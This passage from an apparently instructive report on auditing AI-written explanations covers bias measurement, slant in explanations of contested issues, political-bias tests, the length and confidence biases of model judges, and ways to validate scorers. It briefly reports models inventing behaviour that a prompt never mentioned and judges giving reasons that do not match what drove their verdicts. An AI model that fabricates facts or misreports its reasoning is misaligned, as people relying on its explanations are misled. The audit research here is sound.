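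The effect sizes are no better as evidence. Each is the average absolute difference divided by the standard deviation of the absolute differences, and they range from 0.46 for word count to 0.86 for reading level. Normally distributed noise with no bias would give about 1.32. The study's values are lower because a few pairs differed much more than the rest, which raises the standard deviation more than the average. Half the pairs differed by no more than 13.5 words, but the average difference was 29.9.

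This also makes the effect size a misleading way to rank attributes. The study ranks religion as having the greatest disparity because it had the highest average effect size, 0.82. But a few extreme pairs would lower the effect size, so religion's high value may mean only that its differences were more uniform.

None of this shows that the models treated the groups equally. The study did not measure how much explanations differ within placebo pairs, a comparison that could settle the matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much such a comparison can change a conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1 percent of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. The difference could easily be chance.

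They then repeated an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical decisions, this time comparing the effect of each change with that of a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still detect bias, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. These tests covered answers rather than explanations, but the comparison with paraphrases probably matters for explanations too, because they have many more words that can change.

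Other audits include similar checks. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency departments, includes a placebo swap that replaces one Black woman's name with another, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names per group and reports the noise from repeated runs and the smallest effect it could detect. Two names per group is a small sample, but comparing them can show when an apparent group difference depends on one name.

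### Whether a token limit cut Qwen3's explanations short

Veldanda found by far the largest differences in length in Qwen3 32B, whose paired explanations differed by 74.0 words on average, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. These differences suggest unequal treatment, but the experiment's settings could also have caused them.

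Qwen3 can reason at length before it answers. The study limited each response to 512 tokens and removed the reasoning before measuring the explanation. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, a response with 450 tokens of reasoning would have only 62 left for the explanation, and longer reasoning could leave none.

Several sources make this likely. According to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, Qwen3 32B reasons by default, and its developers recommend allowing 32,768 tokens for most queries. They also warn that the model may repeat itself endlessly if it reasons at a temperature of zero, the setting the study used. Groq, the service that ran the model, describes reasoning as part of the output and warns that even 1,024 tokens may be too few for complex problems. Its *Qwen3-32B* page lists a maximum of 40,960.

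Experiments with the same family of models show how the problem arises. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) limited the smaller Qwen3 8B to 256 tokens on school mathematics questions. The model used all 256 on reasoning, and the average length of the answer was zero. When a prompt in another test asked the model to keep its reasoning to 512 tokens, it used 667 on average. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports that Qwen3 32B wrote an average of 883 words of reasoning on a set of arithmetic problems that it answered perfectly with or without reasoning.

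The ranking of the models fits this account. GPT-OSS 120B, which also reasons before it answers, had the second-largest differences overall. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which do not reason first, had the smallest. But explaining a decision may take less reasoning than solving mathematics problems, and the study does not report how many responses reached the limit.

The saved explanations could show whether reasoning used up the limit. If it did, many of the short outputs should be empty, and others should stop in the middle of a sentence. Complete explanations of five or six words would suggest that the model's style was the cause instead. If the software that removed the reasoning looked for a marker at the end of it, and the limit had cut that marker off, the software might have left all the unfinished reasoning in place and counted it as a long explanation.

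An auditor can avoid the problem by turning reasoning off or raising the limit, and by recording why each response ended. If the bank also uses a low limit, its applicants will receive shortened letters too, so the auditor should test whether letters to one group reach the limit more often.

### Two prompts for reducing the differences

Veldanda also tested instructing Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B either to ignore personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging, reading level, vocabulary or technical terms. When Qwen3 was told to ignore personal characteristics, the average difference in length rose from 74.0 to 101.1 words, though not significantly. The number of distinct points became slightly more equal only for GPT-OSS.

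The study therefore suggests that training builds these differences into the models. But an instruction to be fair would also fail to remove them if they are mostly random variation or caused by a token limit.

The one large improvement was in how much explanations change with the decision. The study calls this measure the Explanation Faithfulness Proxy (EFP). It compares an explanation of the stated decision, $e_d$, with the same model's explanation of the opposite decision, $e_{\neg d}$:

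$$\text{EFP} = 1 - \cos(\text{embed}(e_d), \text{embed}(e_{\neg d}))$$

Here "embed" turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. A score near zero therefore means the model writes much the same explanation for a refusal as for an approval. With the two instructions, the average difference in EFP between paired people fell from 0.344 to about 0.02 for GPT-OSS and from 0.128 to between 0.02 and 0.03 for Qwen3.

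As Veldanda acknowledges, a smaller difference may not be an improvement. Suppose Anna's explanation has an EFP of 0.5 and Thomas's has 0.2. An instruction that raises Thomas's score to 0.5 removes the difference, and both then receive an explanation that depends on the decision. An instruction that lowers both scores to 0.02 also removes the difference, but both then receive an explanation that would fit either decision.

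Reporting the average EFP before and after each instruction would help distinguish these outcomes. An auditor should also try an irrelevant instruction of the same length, because any extra text at the start of a prompt might change how a model writes. Neither check would show whether the reasons are true, since a model can write two very different explanations that are both false.

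## Testing explanations of contested matters for slant

A language model that explains a dispute about who is at fault has to choose which causes to mention, whom to hold responsible and whose complaints to take seriously. The explanation is slanted if these choices favour one side without good reason, even if it insults no one. People disagree about what counts as a good reason, so an auditor has to define one before scoring anything.

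### How a polite text takes sides

Suppose one person asks a chatbot why some tenants are late with their rent, and another asks why some landlords are late with repairs. Each column of this table shows an invented answer, split into its four sentences.

| What the sentence does | Answer about tenants | Answer about landlords |
|---|---|---|
| Names a cause | "Rents have risen faster than wages." | "Some landlords put off spending money." |
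| Assigns responsibility | "Cities need to build more affordable homes." | "Landlords need to plan for repairs." |
| Gives or withholds the benefit of the doubt | "Most late tenants are doing their best." | "Some blame a shortage of builders, but this may be an excuse." |
| Judges a complaint | "Their anger about late fees is understandable." | "Their complaints about housing rules are often about profit." |

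Both answers are polite, and every sentence in them could be true. But someone who read both would probably conclude that tenants are late because of their circumstances and landlords because of their choices. Counting positive and negative words would be a poor test for this slant, because a sentence like "Landlords need to plan for repairs" contains no negative word yet puts the responsibility on landlords.

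The four features come from *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026), which also gives real examples. In one, Han asked a model why a woman in a workplace conflict might be judged as lacking emotional control, then asked the same question about a man. The answer about the woman attributed the judgment to a stereotype held by observers, while the answer about the man attributed it to his own behaviour, such as a raised voice. The model had made up this behaviour, since the question mentioned none.

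### Labels, roles and evidence

The difference between those two answers might be unfair, or it might reflect a real difference in how people judge men and women. To help tell these apart, Han asks about each situation in three ways. In one situation, an employee's colleagues keep interrupting in meetings.

The first version uses group labels. One prompt describes a Black employee and the other a White employee, and everything else is the same.

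The second version replaces the labels with roles, and neither of its two prompts mentions race. One prompt describes a role in which a person has less authority by default, has to defend their right to speak, and can lose credibility when interrupted. The other describes a role in which people normally treat the person as an authority.

The third version brings back the labels and adds explicit evidence. The model has to explain why an employee was interrupted in four cases, which combine each race (Black or White) with each level of authority (little or normal). If the explanation changes with authority and not with race, the model is following the evidence.

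Han wrote 32 families of prompts on subjects such as hiring, promotion, parental leave and security screening. Each family has nine prompts: two with labels, two with roles, four with evidence, and one about the general principle. GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each answered all 288 prompts.

Han found that the label comparison alone overstated the evidence of bias in 12 of the 32 families for GPT-5.1 and 11 for GPT-5 mini. In these families, the two groups received clearly different explanations, but the difference shrank when roles replaced the labels. The original difference could still be harmful, because if it appears only when the prompt mentions race, the mention of race may well have caused it. Han classified the remaining families as stable, but not all of them show bias, because this category includes families with little difference in any version.

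A difference between roles may show only that the model used information in the role prompt. In another family, for example, the prompt states that people readily see one role's behaviour as threatening, and the model's explanation repeats this. Han based the role descriptions on published sources, with the help of AI, but did not check every description for accuracy.

### Three scores for the same answers

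Han used language models to score how differently each pair of answers treated the two sides. The table shows the average scores from three scoring methods applied to the same GPT-5.1 answers. A higher score means a larger difference.

| Scoring method | Labels | Roles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older overall score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| Score based on separate features, such as framing | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
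| Direct comparison of the two answers | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

The older method found the largest differences when the prompts used group labels, which is where the other two methods found the smallest. On a small set of more controversial topics, the average difference between labels was 1.25 by the feature method and zero by direct comparison. An auditor could therefore report a strong slant or none from the same answers, depending on the scoring method.

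The table also casts doubt on the figure of 12 families. A family needed a label score of at least 2 to be counted, so 12 families would contribute at least 24 points. If no family scored below zero, the average over all 32 would be at least 0.75. But the average was 0.656 under the feature method, which Han says produced the count, so either some scores were negative or one of the figures is wrong. The count of 11 for GPT-5 mini does not have this problem.

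Two readers independently reviewed 20 selected cases. They broadly agreed on eight and disagreed on six. In the other six, the score measured something different from what the readers had noticed. In one of these, the prompt said women were underrepresented and had to meet a higher standard. The model answered that a policy of hiring more women should be defended, and that the men it excluded should not call it reverse discrimination. Both answers support the policy, so a score based on the difference between them would miss any slant they share.

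The study shows that this kind of slant can occur and is hard to score, but it used only two related models and 20 hand-picked cases, so it doesn't show how common the slant is.

### How developers test for political slant

AI companies also test their models for slant on political questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged in each direction. On immigration, the mildly conservative question is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

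GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a valid reason.

The fourth is closest to Han's kind of slant. Lower scores are better, though even the sample answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones.

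Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. This could be a political slant in the models, or the questions may differ in how provocative they are. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative one mentions an invasion and asks about using the army.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics, show signs of political bias. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share were the same for ChatGPT's responses, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal about one in 575 of the political ones. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions the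 evaluation again but gives no new scores.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, which combine 150 topics with nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or a funny story. In one pair, one prompt is about Democratic healthcare policies and the other is about Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Separately, it recorded whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model being tested refused the task.

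Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 66 percent. The conditions were not quite equal, because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgement of even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human raters in a similar test agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. The models were more consistent than people, but they could still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

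Later Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3 percent of pairs without standing instructions, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1 percent of the requests, down from 5.1 percent. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user.

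*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports that three newer Claude models scored 99 percent for even-handedness in October 2026. The site also ran its own test, in which graders from other developers judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm a rate of 99 percent, because even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent.

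A high score on Anthropic's test is only partial evidence that a model explains contested matters without slant. Many of the prompts ask for help with one side's case, and a model can pass by arguing equally well for both sides. It could still slant its answer when someone simply asks why tenants pay late.

A test from outside the industry comes closer to measuring which side models take. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts by six models, covering 107 issues in Swedish politics and 77 writing tasks. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and usually came out near the middle. Grok was the exception and differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.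 The middle is also a political position, so a model that always argued for it would not be neutral towards people on either side.

### US rules for models that agencies buy

US federal agencies must consider political neutrality when they buy language models. The rules are in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), an Office of Management and Budget memorandum that sets out two principles and implements an executive order of July 2025.

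The principle of truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not skew their answers to suit an ideology. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

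New contracts must require compliance with both principles, and agencies should add the requirement to existing contracts where feasible. The Department of Energy (2026) issued purchasing guidance based on the memorandum. Sellers must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users, and a way to report biased output. Agencies can also ask for the results and methods of bias tests, and the memorandum gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

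The rules do not apply to national security systems, though the memorandum encourages agencies to follow them there. They also do not cover a private bank's letters to its customers. They expire in December 2027 unless the Office extends them.

The memorandum sets no pass mark and prescribes no test. It also doesn't explain what to do if the two principles conflict. If the evidence showed that most late tenants had lost their jobs and most late landlords had simply delayed, a truthful answer would present tenants more favorably. Someone who judged neutrality by equal treatment could call that answer biased.

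### When an unequal explanation is fair

Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The case for equal treatment is that an auditor can check it without deciding who is right, and that it limits the power of a company whose model explains politics to millions of people.

The main objection to treating two sides identically is that it can misrepresent an unequal situation. Han warns that identical treatment may leave out relevant history, evidence or differences in power. A landlord who delays a repair may save money while the tenant goes without heating, so describing the two kinds of delay in the same way could be misleading. But Han also warns that extra context for one side may excuse harm or present the other side's complaint as the problem. As with the relevant-facts standard for letters, the result depends on who decides what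 is relevant.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that an answer is neutral if equal percentages of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and those percentages are as high as possible. For example, approval from 70 percent of both tenants and landlords would be better than approval from 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. Stray argues that accuracy is not enough, because a text can deceive with true facts alone. The drawback of relying on approval is that people may reject an accurate answer because they dislike it.

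People on opposite sides sometimes see slant in the same direction. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats thought language models leaned left on contentious topics.

The four views would set different conditions for the answers about tenants and landlords.

| View | What would count as a pass |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Both answers give circumstances and choices similar weight, and take both groups' complaints equally seriously. |
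| Evidence decides | The answers differ only as far as reliable evidence about late rent and late repairs differs. |
| Unequal circumstances matter | The answer about tenants may give more context, because they have less power, but neither answer dismisses a complaint without evidence. |
| Equal approval | Large and equal shares of tenants and landlords say that the answers include their perspective fairly. |

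The invented answers fail the equal-treatment test. They might pass the evidence test, but only if data supported the claims about wages, excuses and profit. They fail the third test unless there is evidence that landlords' complaints are about profit. Someone would have to ask tenants and landlords to find out whether the answers pass the fourth.

An auditor can learn more by adding facts to the prompts, as in Han's third version. Suppose the prompts state that both the tenants and the landlords had enough money and chose to wait. Supporters of equal treatment and people who want the evidence to decide should then agree that both answers must mention that choice. The auditor can then reverse the original assumptions, so that the tenants had the money and the landlords could not find a builder. If the model still blames the housing market for the late rent and the landlords for the late repairs,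 the evidence cannot justify the difference.

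## Choosing who scores the explanations

To score letters, an auditor can use fixed rules such as word counts, a language-model judge (a model that scores or compares texts), or people. Fixed rules always give the same letter the same score but don't account for its meaning. Model judges can score thousands of letters cheaply, but padding or a confident tone may skew their scores. People are slow and often disagree.

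### Matching the scorer to the fault

| Fault | Suitable scorer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary length | A rule counts the words, and a person or a tested judge marks those that add nothing | A rule cannot tell a repeated reason from a useful warning |
| Inconsistency | A judge finds what the letter says about each feature, and a rule compares this with the SHAP table | Finding the statement takes reading, but comparing two signs does not |
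| Overconfident wording | People say what probability each phrase conveys, a rule applies their answers, and experts check the claims | Judges read many phrases as more confident than people do |
| Slant | People from both sides, with a judge to sort large numbers of texts | Judges' scores for the same answers can change with the scoring method |

These divisions of labour avoid asking a judge for an overall verdict on faithfulness, which it usually cannot determine from the text. In *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 rated explanations from SHAP and four other technical methods. Its ratings correlated at 0.693 with those of 48 people. But its faithfulness ratings for SHAP and a similar method barely correlated (−0.127) with the results of a technical test that removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. The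 prompt named the method behind each explanation, and the method accounted for most of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating the methods' reputations.

### Judges and padded answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. Each pair contained an answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version that added no facts, averaging 178 words. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40 percent of its length.

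| Judge | Bias, plain prompt | Bias, step-by-step prompt | Bias, combined method | Preferred the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured padding, GPT-4o was near neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers. That lean was six pairs out of 50, so it could be due to chance. Even the judges that favoured padding usually detected missing content.

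Soumik tested nine remedies for bias, including the combined method, in which the judge reasons step by step, gives scores on five criteria, and makes each comparison in both orders. Conflicting verdicts count as a tie. On 400 other comparisons, this method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human judgments from 58.0 to 69.5 percent. But in the padding test it moved four of the five judges towards the longer answer, so a remedy can bring a judge closer to people's preferences and still make it worse at scoring length.

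Soumik ran these tests in the spring of 2025, and newer judges behave differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted how often padding changed a verdict, then subtracted the changes that occurred when they simply sent the same prompt again:

$$E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

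CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition, and RR is the share that stay the same after the padding. If a judge repeats 96 percent of its verdicts but keeps only 80 percent after padding, the excess $E$ is 16 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call this excess a bias only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for $E$ is above 5 points.

By this rule, all five judges were biased against padding on the better answer, although the prompt told them to ignore length. Some of these changes may have been justified. Both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so padding could have removed the better one's advantage. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed the effect, because a judge biased against padding would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each cue on both answers.

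They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. But all eight decision models changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. Emotional tone also biased the 2026 language-model judges, so an auditor should test either kind of judge before using it to compare the accuracy of warm and cold letters.

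### Cues that also change the judge's reasons

Reading a judge's reasons may not reveal that padding influenced it, because the judge may describe the padding as a merit. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied this with five small open models that compared pairs of summaries with the same content. They padded one summary or rewrote it to sound surer, then looked for four effects:

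- how much more often the judge chose the altered summary
- what share of the movement in verdicts went towards that summary, rather than towards the other one or a tie
- how far the meaning of the judge's explanation changed when its verdict did not, from 0 (no change) to 1
- how many explanations matched the cue, for example by praising padding as "detail".

The table gives the range across the five judges for padded summaries.

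| Measure | Plain prompt | Criteria prompt | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Share of movement towards it | 35–70% | 90–97% | 0–18% |
| Change in the explanation | 0.14–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Explanations that matched the cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Confident rewriting had similar effects. The second measure can make a small effect look large. If the padded summary wins one percentage point more often and no other outcome becomes more common, the share is 100 percent.

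The criteria prompt, which told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, did worse than the plain prompt. Proof-Before-Preference, the evidence-first remedy, uses the same criteria but has the judge write notes with quotations before stating a preference. The judge cannot change these notes afterwards and must base its scores and verdict on them alone.

This remedy nearly eliminated the shift, but it also made judges call 82 to 94 percent of the unaltered pairs a tie, compared with almost none under the plain prompt. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that called everything a tie would also be unaffected by every cue, so an auditor should check that the method still detects real differences. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and much larger judges may respond differently.

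### Warning a judge or asking it to check itself

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried two simpler remedies on stronger models. They either warned the judge about a particular bias before it chose an answer, or asked it to look for that bias in its first verdict and then reconsider. In the authority test, the wrong answers contained invented citations. In the confidence test, the wrong answers sounded certain and the correct ones hesitant. Each test had 500 questions, and the table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer.

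| Judge and test | No remedy | Warning | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, confidence | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, confidence | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, confidence | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Warnings worked better than self-checks against invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 originally made 106 errors in that test. The warning fixed 62 of them and the self-check fixed 28. In one self-check, the judge labelled a cited paper fraudulent but reported no bias in its choice of the answer that cited it, on the grounds that this answer addressed the question more directly. Self-checking worked better against padding, where it raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4 to 91.6 percent and the warning did not help.

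The high scores in the confidence test may not carry over to letters, because the test asked factual questions and a judge that knows the answer can ignore the tone. Tone mattered more when there was no correct answer to look up. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models gave job applicants' confident interview answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610.

The confidence warning is an instruction to the judge to ignore how sure a text sounds. It suits checking a letter's accuracy, but it would keep the judge from detecting overconfident wording, so the auditor needs a separate prompt for each check.

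The auditor should also not tell a judge which letters look suspicious. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed for itself that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still lowered its score for the work from 0.99 to 0.70 after reading a false note from an "expert". For the same reason, the auditor should remove names and other signs of group membership before a judge compares letters to different groups.

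### Expert and lay raters

People can be poor judges of accuracy too. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 9 experts and 11 lay people to rate explanations of loan and diabetes predictions. For each of 20 dialogues, they compared a fixed template with text written by an OpenAI model. Both groups found the model's text more coherent, plausible and useful, but they differed in how they rated its factual correctness (from 1 to 5).

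| Raters and explanations | Template | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all explanations | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Lay raters, all explanations | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Experts, SHAP explanations | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Lay raters, SHAP explanations | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The lay raters slightly preferred the model's accuracy, but the preference was not significant (p = 0.42), so it is safer to conclude that they did not notice the overall drop in accuracy that the experts reported. The experts were especially critical of the SHAP explanations, in which the model sometimes confused positive and negative effects. Technical problems hid some of the SHAP graphs from participants, which may also have affected the ratings.

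An auditor should therefore ask people who can read a SHAP table to check whether a letter is accurate, and ask people like the bank's applicants whether it is clear. Averaging the two groups' scores would hide that only the experts saw a problem.

Expertise does not make ratings reliable, though. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement about factual correctness on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even among the three raters in each group who agreed most, agreement was only 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for lay raters. A narrower question, such as "Does the letter say that the credit history counted for or against the applicant?", leaves less room for disagreement.

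People may also reward length. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that an explanation's word count correlated at 0.458 with people's ratings and 0.506 with language models' ratings. The longer explanations may have contained more information, but a language model's ratings could also match people's because both give padded explanations higher scores.

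### Testing a scorer before using it

The auditor should start by having at least two people independently score a sample of letters, without seeing the candidate scorer's results. Thirty letters are too few, since *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that its agreement figures from 30 documents were unreliable.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when a fault is rare. If 5 percent of letters contain a contradiction, a scorer that never reports one is right 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

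$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses each label. For the scorer that never reports a contradiction, both are 0.95, so kappa is zero. The sample should include enough faulty letters to test whether the scorer can find them.

Agreement between people shows what a judge could realistically achieve. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. If people disagree much more than that, the categories may be too fine. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used four categories for what a model did with a claim the user had challenged. Where two people agreed, the judge chose the same category only 44.9 percent of the time, but this rose to 85.2 percent when the only categories were keeping or dropping the claim.

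Agreement between model judges can't replace checking their scores against people's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other more than three people did, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average score. The judge should also come from a different provider than the model that wrote the letters. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers and its ratings correlated negatively with those of clinical experts (−0.2).

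The auditor then adds decoys, which are letters altered so that the right result is known in advance.

| Decoy | Alteration | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | Repeat the reasons in new words | The scorer reports padding and does not rate the letter as more accurate |
| Cut | Delete one reason | The scorer reports that a reason is missing |
| Overconfident wording | Change "might improve your chances" to "will certainly improve your chances" | The scorer reports stronger wording |
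| Confident error | State a false reason firmly and a true one hesitantly | The scorer still identifies the true reason |

Human scorers need decoys as well. One volunteer in Soumik's study chose "Response 1" in all 30 pairs, and the random order made this easier to notice.

Decoys cover only the biases that the auditor thought of. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for unknown biases, such as a preference for novel information. They then built a deliberately difficult test on which four of five strong judges did no better than guessing.

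The auditor should write the rule for discarding a scorer before seeing any results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) kept a judge only if its kappa with people was at least 0.70 and people rejected no more than 15 percent of the faults it reported. The judge had to meet both limits on the examples used to develop its prompt and again on a new set. For padded decoys, an auditor could use the 5-point margin from Lukassen and colleagues and discard any scorer whose bias score has a 95 percent interval entirely above +0.05. The auditor should also discard a scorer of accuracy or tone if the interval is entirely below −0.05, because length should not affect those scores.

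### A judge that fails on padded decoys

Suppose the auditor wants a judge to choose which of two letters explains a refusal better. People have already chosen the better letter in 100 pairs. They picked the letter shown first in half of the pairs, so chance agreement is 0.5. The judge agrees with them on 86 pairs, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.72, and the judge passes.

The auditor then shows it 50 pairs in which one letter is a padded copy of the other. It chooses the padded letter 35 times and the short one 15 times:

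$$b = \frac{35 - 15}{50} = +0.40$$

The 95 percent interval runs from about +0.15 to +0.65, so the auditor discards the judge. It had passed the earlier test because the longer letter in an ordinary pair often contained a reason that the other left out, so choosing the longer letter was usually right. If the bank padded its letters to men more than its letters to women, this judge would tend to rate the explanations given to men higher.

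The auditor could try the same model again with the evidence-first method, but should use new decoys, because repeated attempts on the same 50 might eventually succeed by luck. To rule out even a small bias, the auditor would need about 1,540 pairs, so that the interval for a judge with no preference stays within 0.05 of zero.

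## Testing what the wording does to readers

A scorer can establish that a letter is padded or overconfident, but not that its wording changes what anyone believes or does. To test that, the auditor has to run an experiment in which people read different explanations of the same cases and then make decisions. In most such experiments, explanations make readers trust or follow a system more. The results differ on whether explanations help readers notice the system's mistakes.

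### Designing the experiment

Suppose a bank employee makes the final decision on each loan after seeing the credit model's recommendation and a narrative that explains it. To test whether the narrative helps, the auditor needs a randomly chosen control group of employees who see only the recommendation.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students answered visual puzzles three times: unaided, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer (either text or a heatmap). Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when the answer appeared and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when the answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Comparing only the first and last stages would have credited the explanation with an accuracy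 gain that came from the answer.

The auditor also needs cases in which the recommendation is wrong. If it is always right, any text that persuades people to agree will seem to improve their decisions. With two options, such as approving and refusing, the share of correct decisions is:

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r_c + (1-a)(1-r_w)$$

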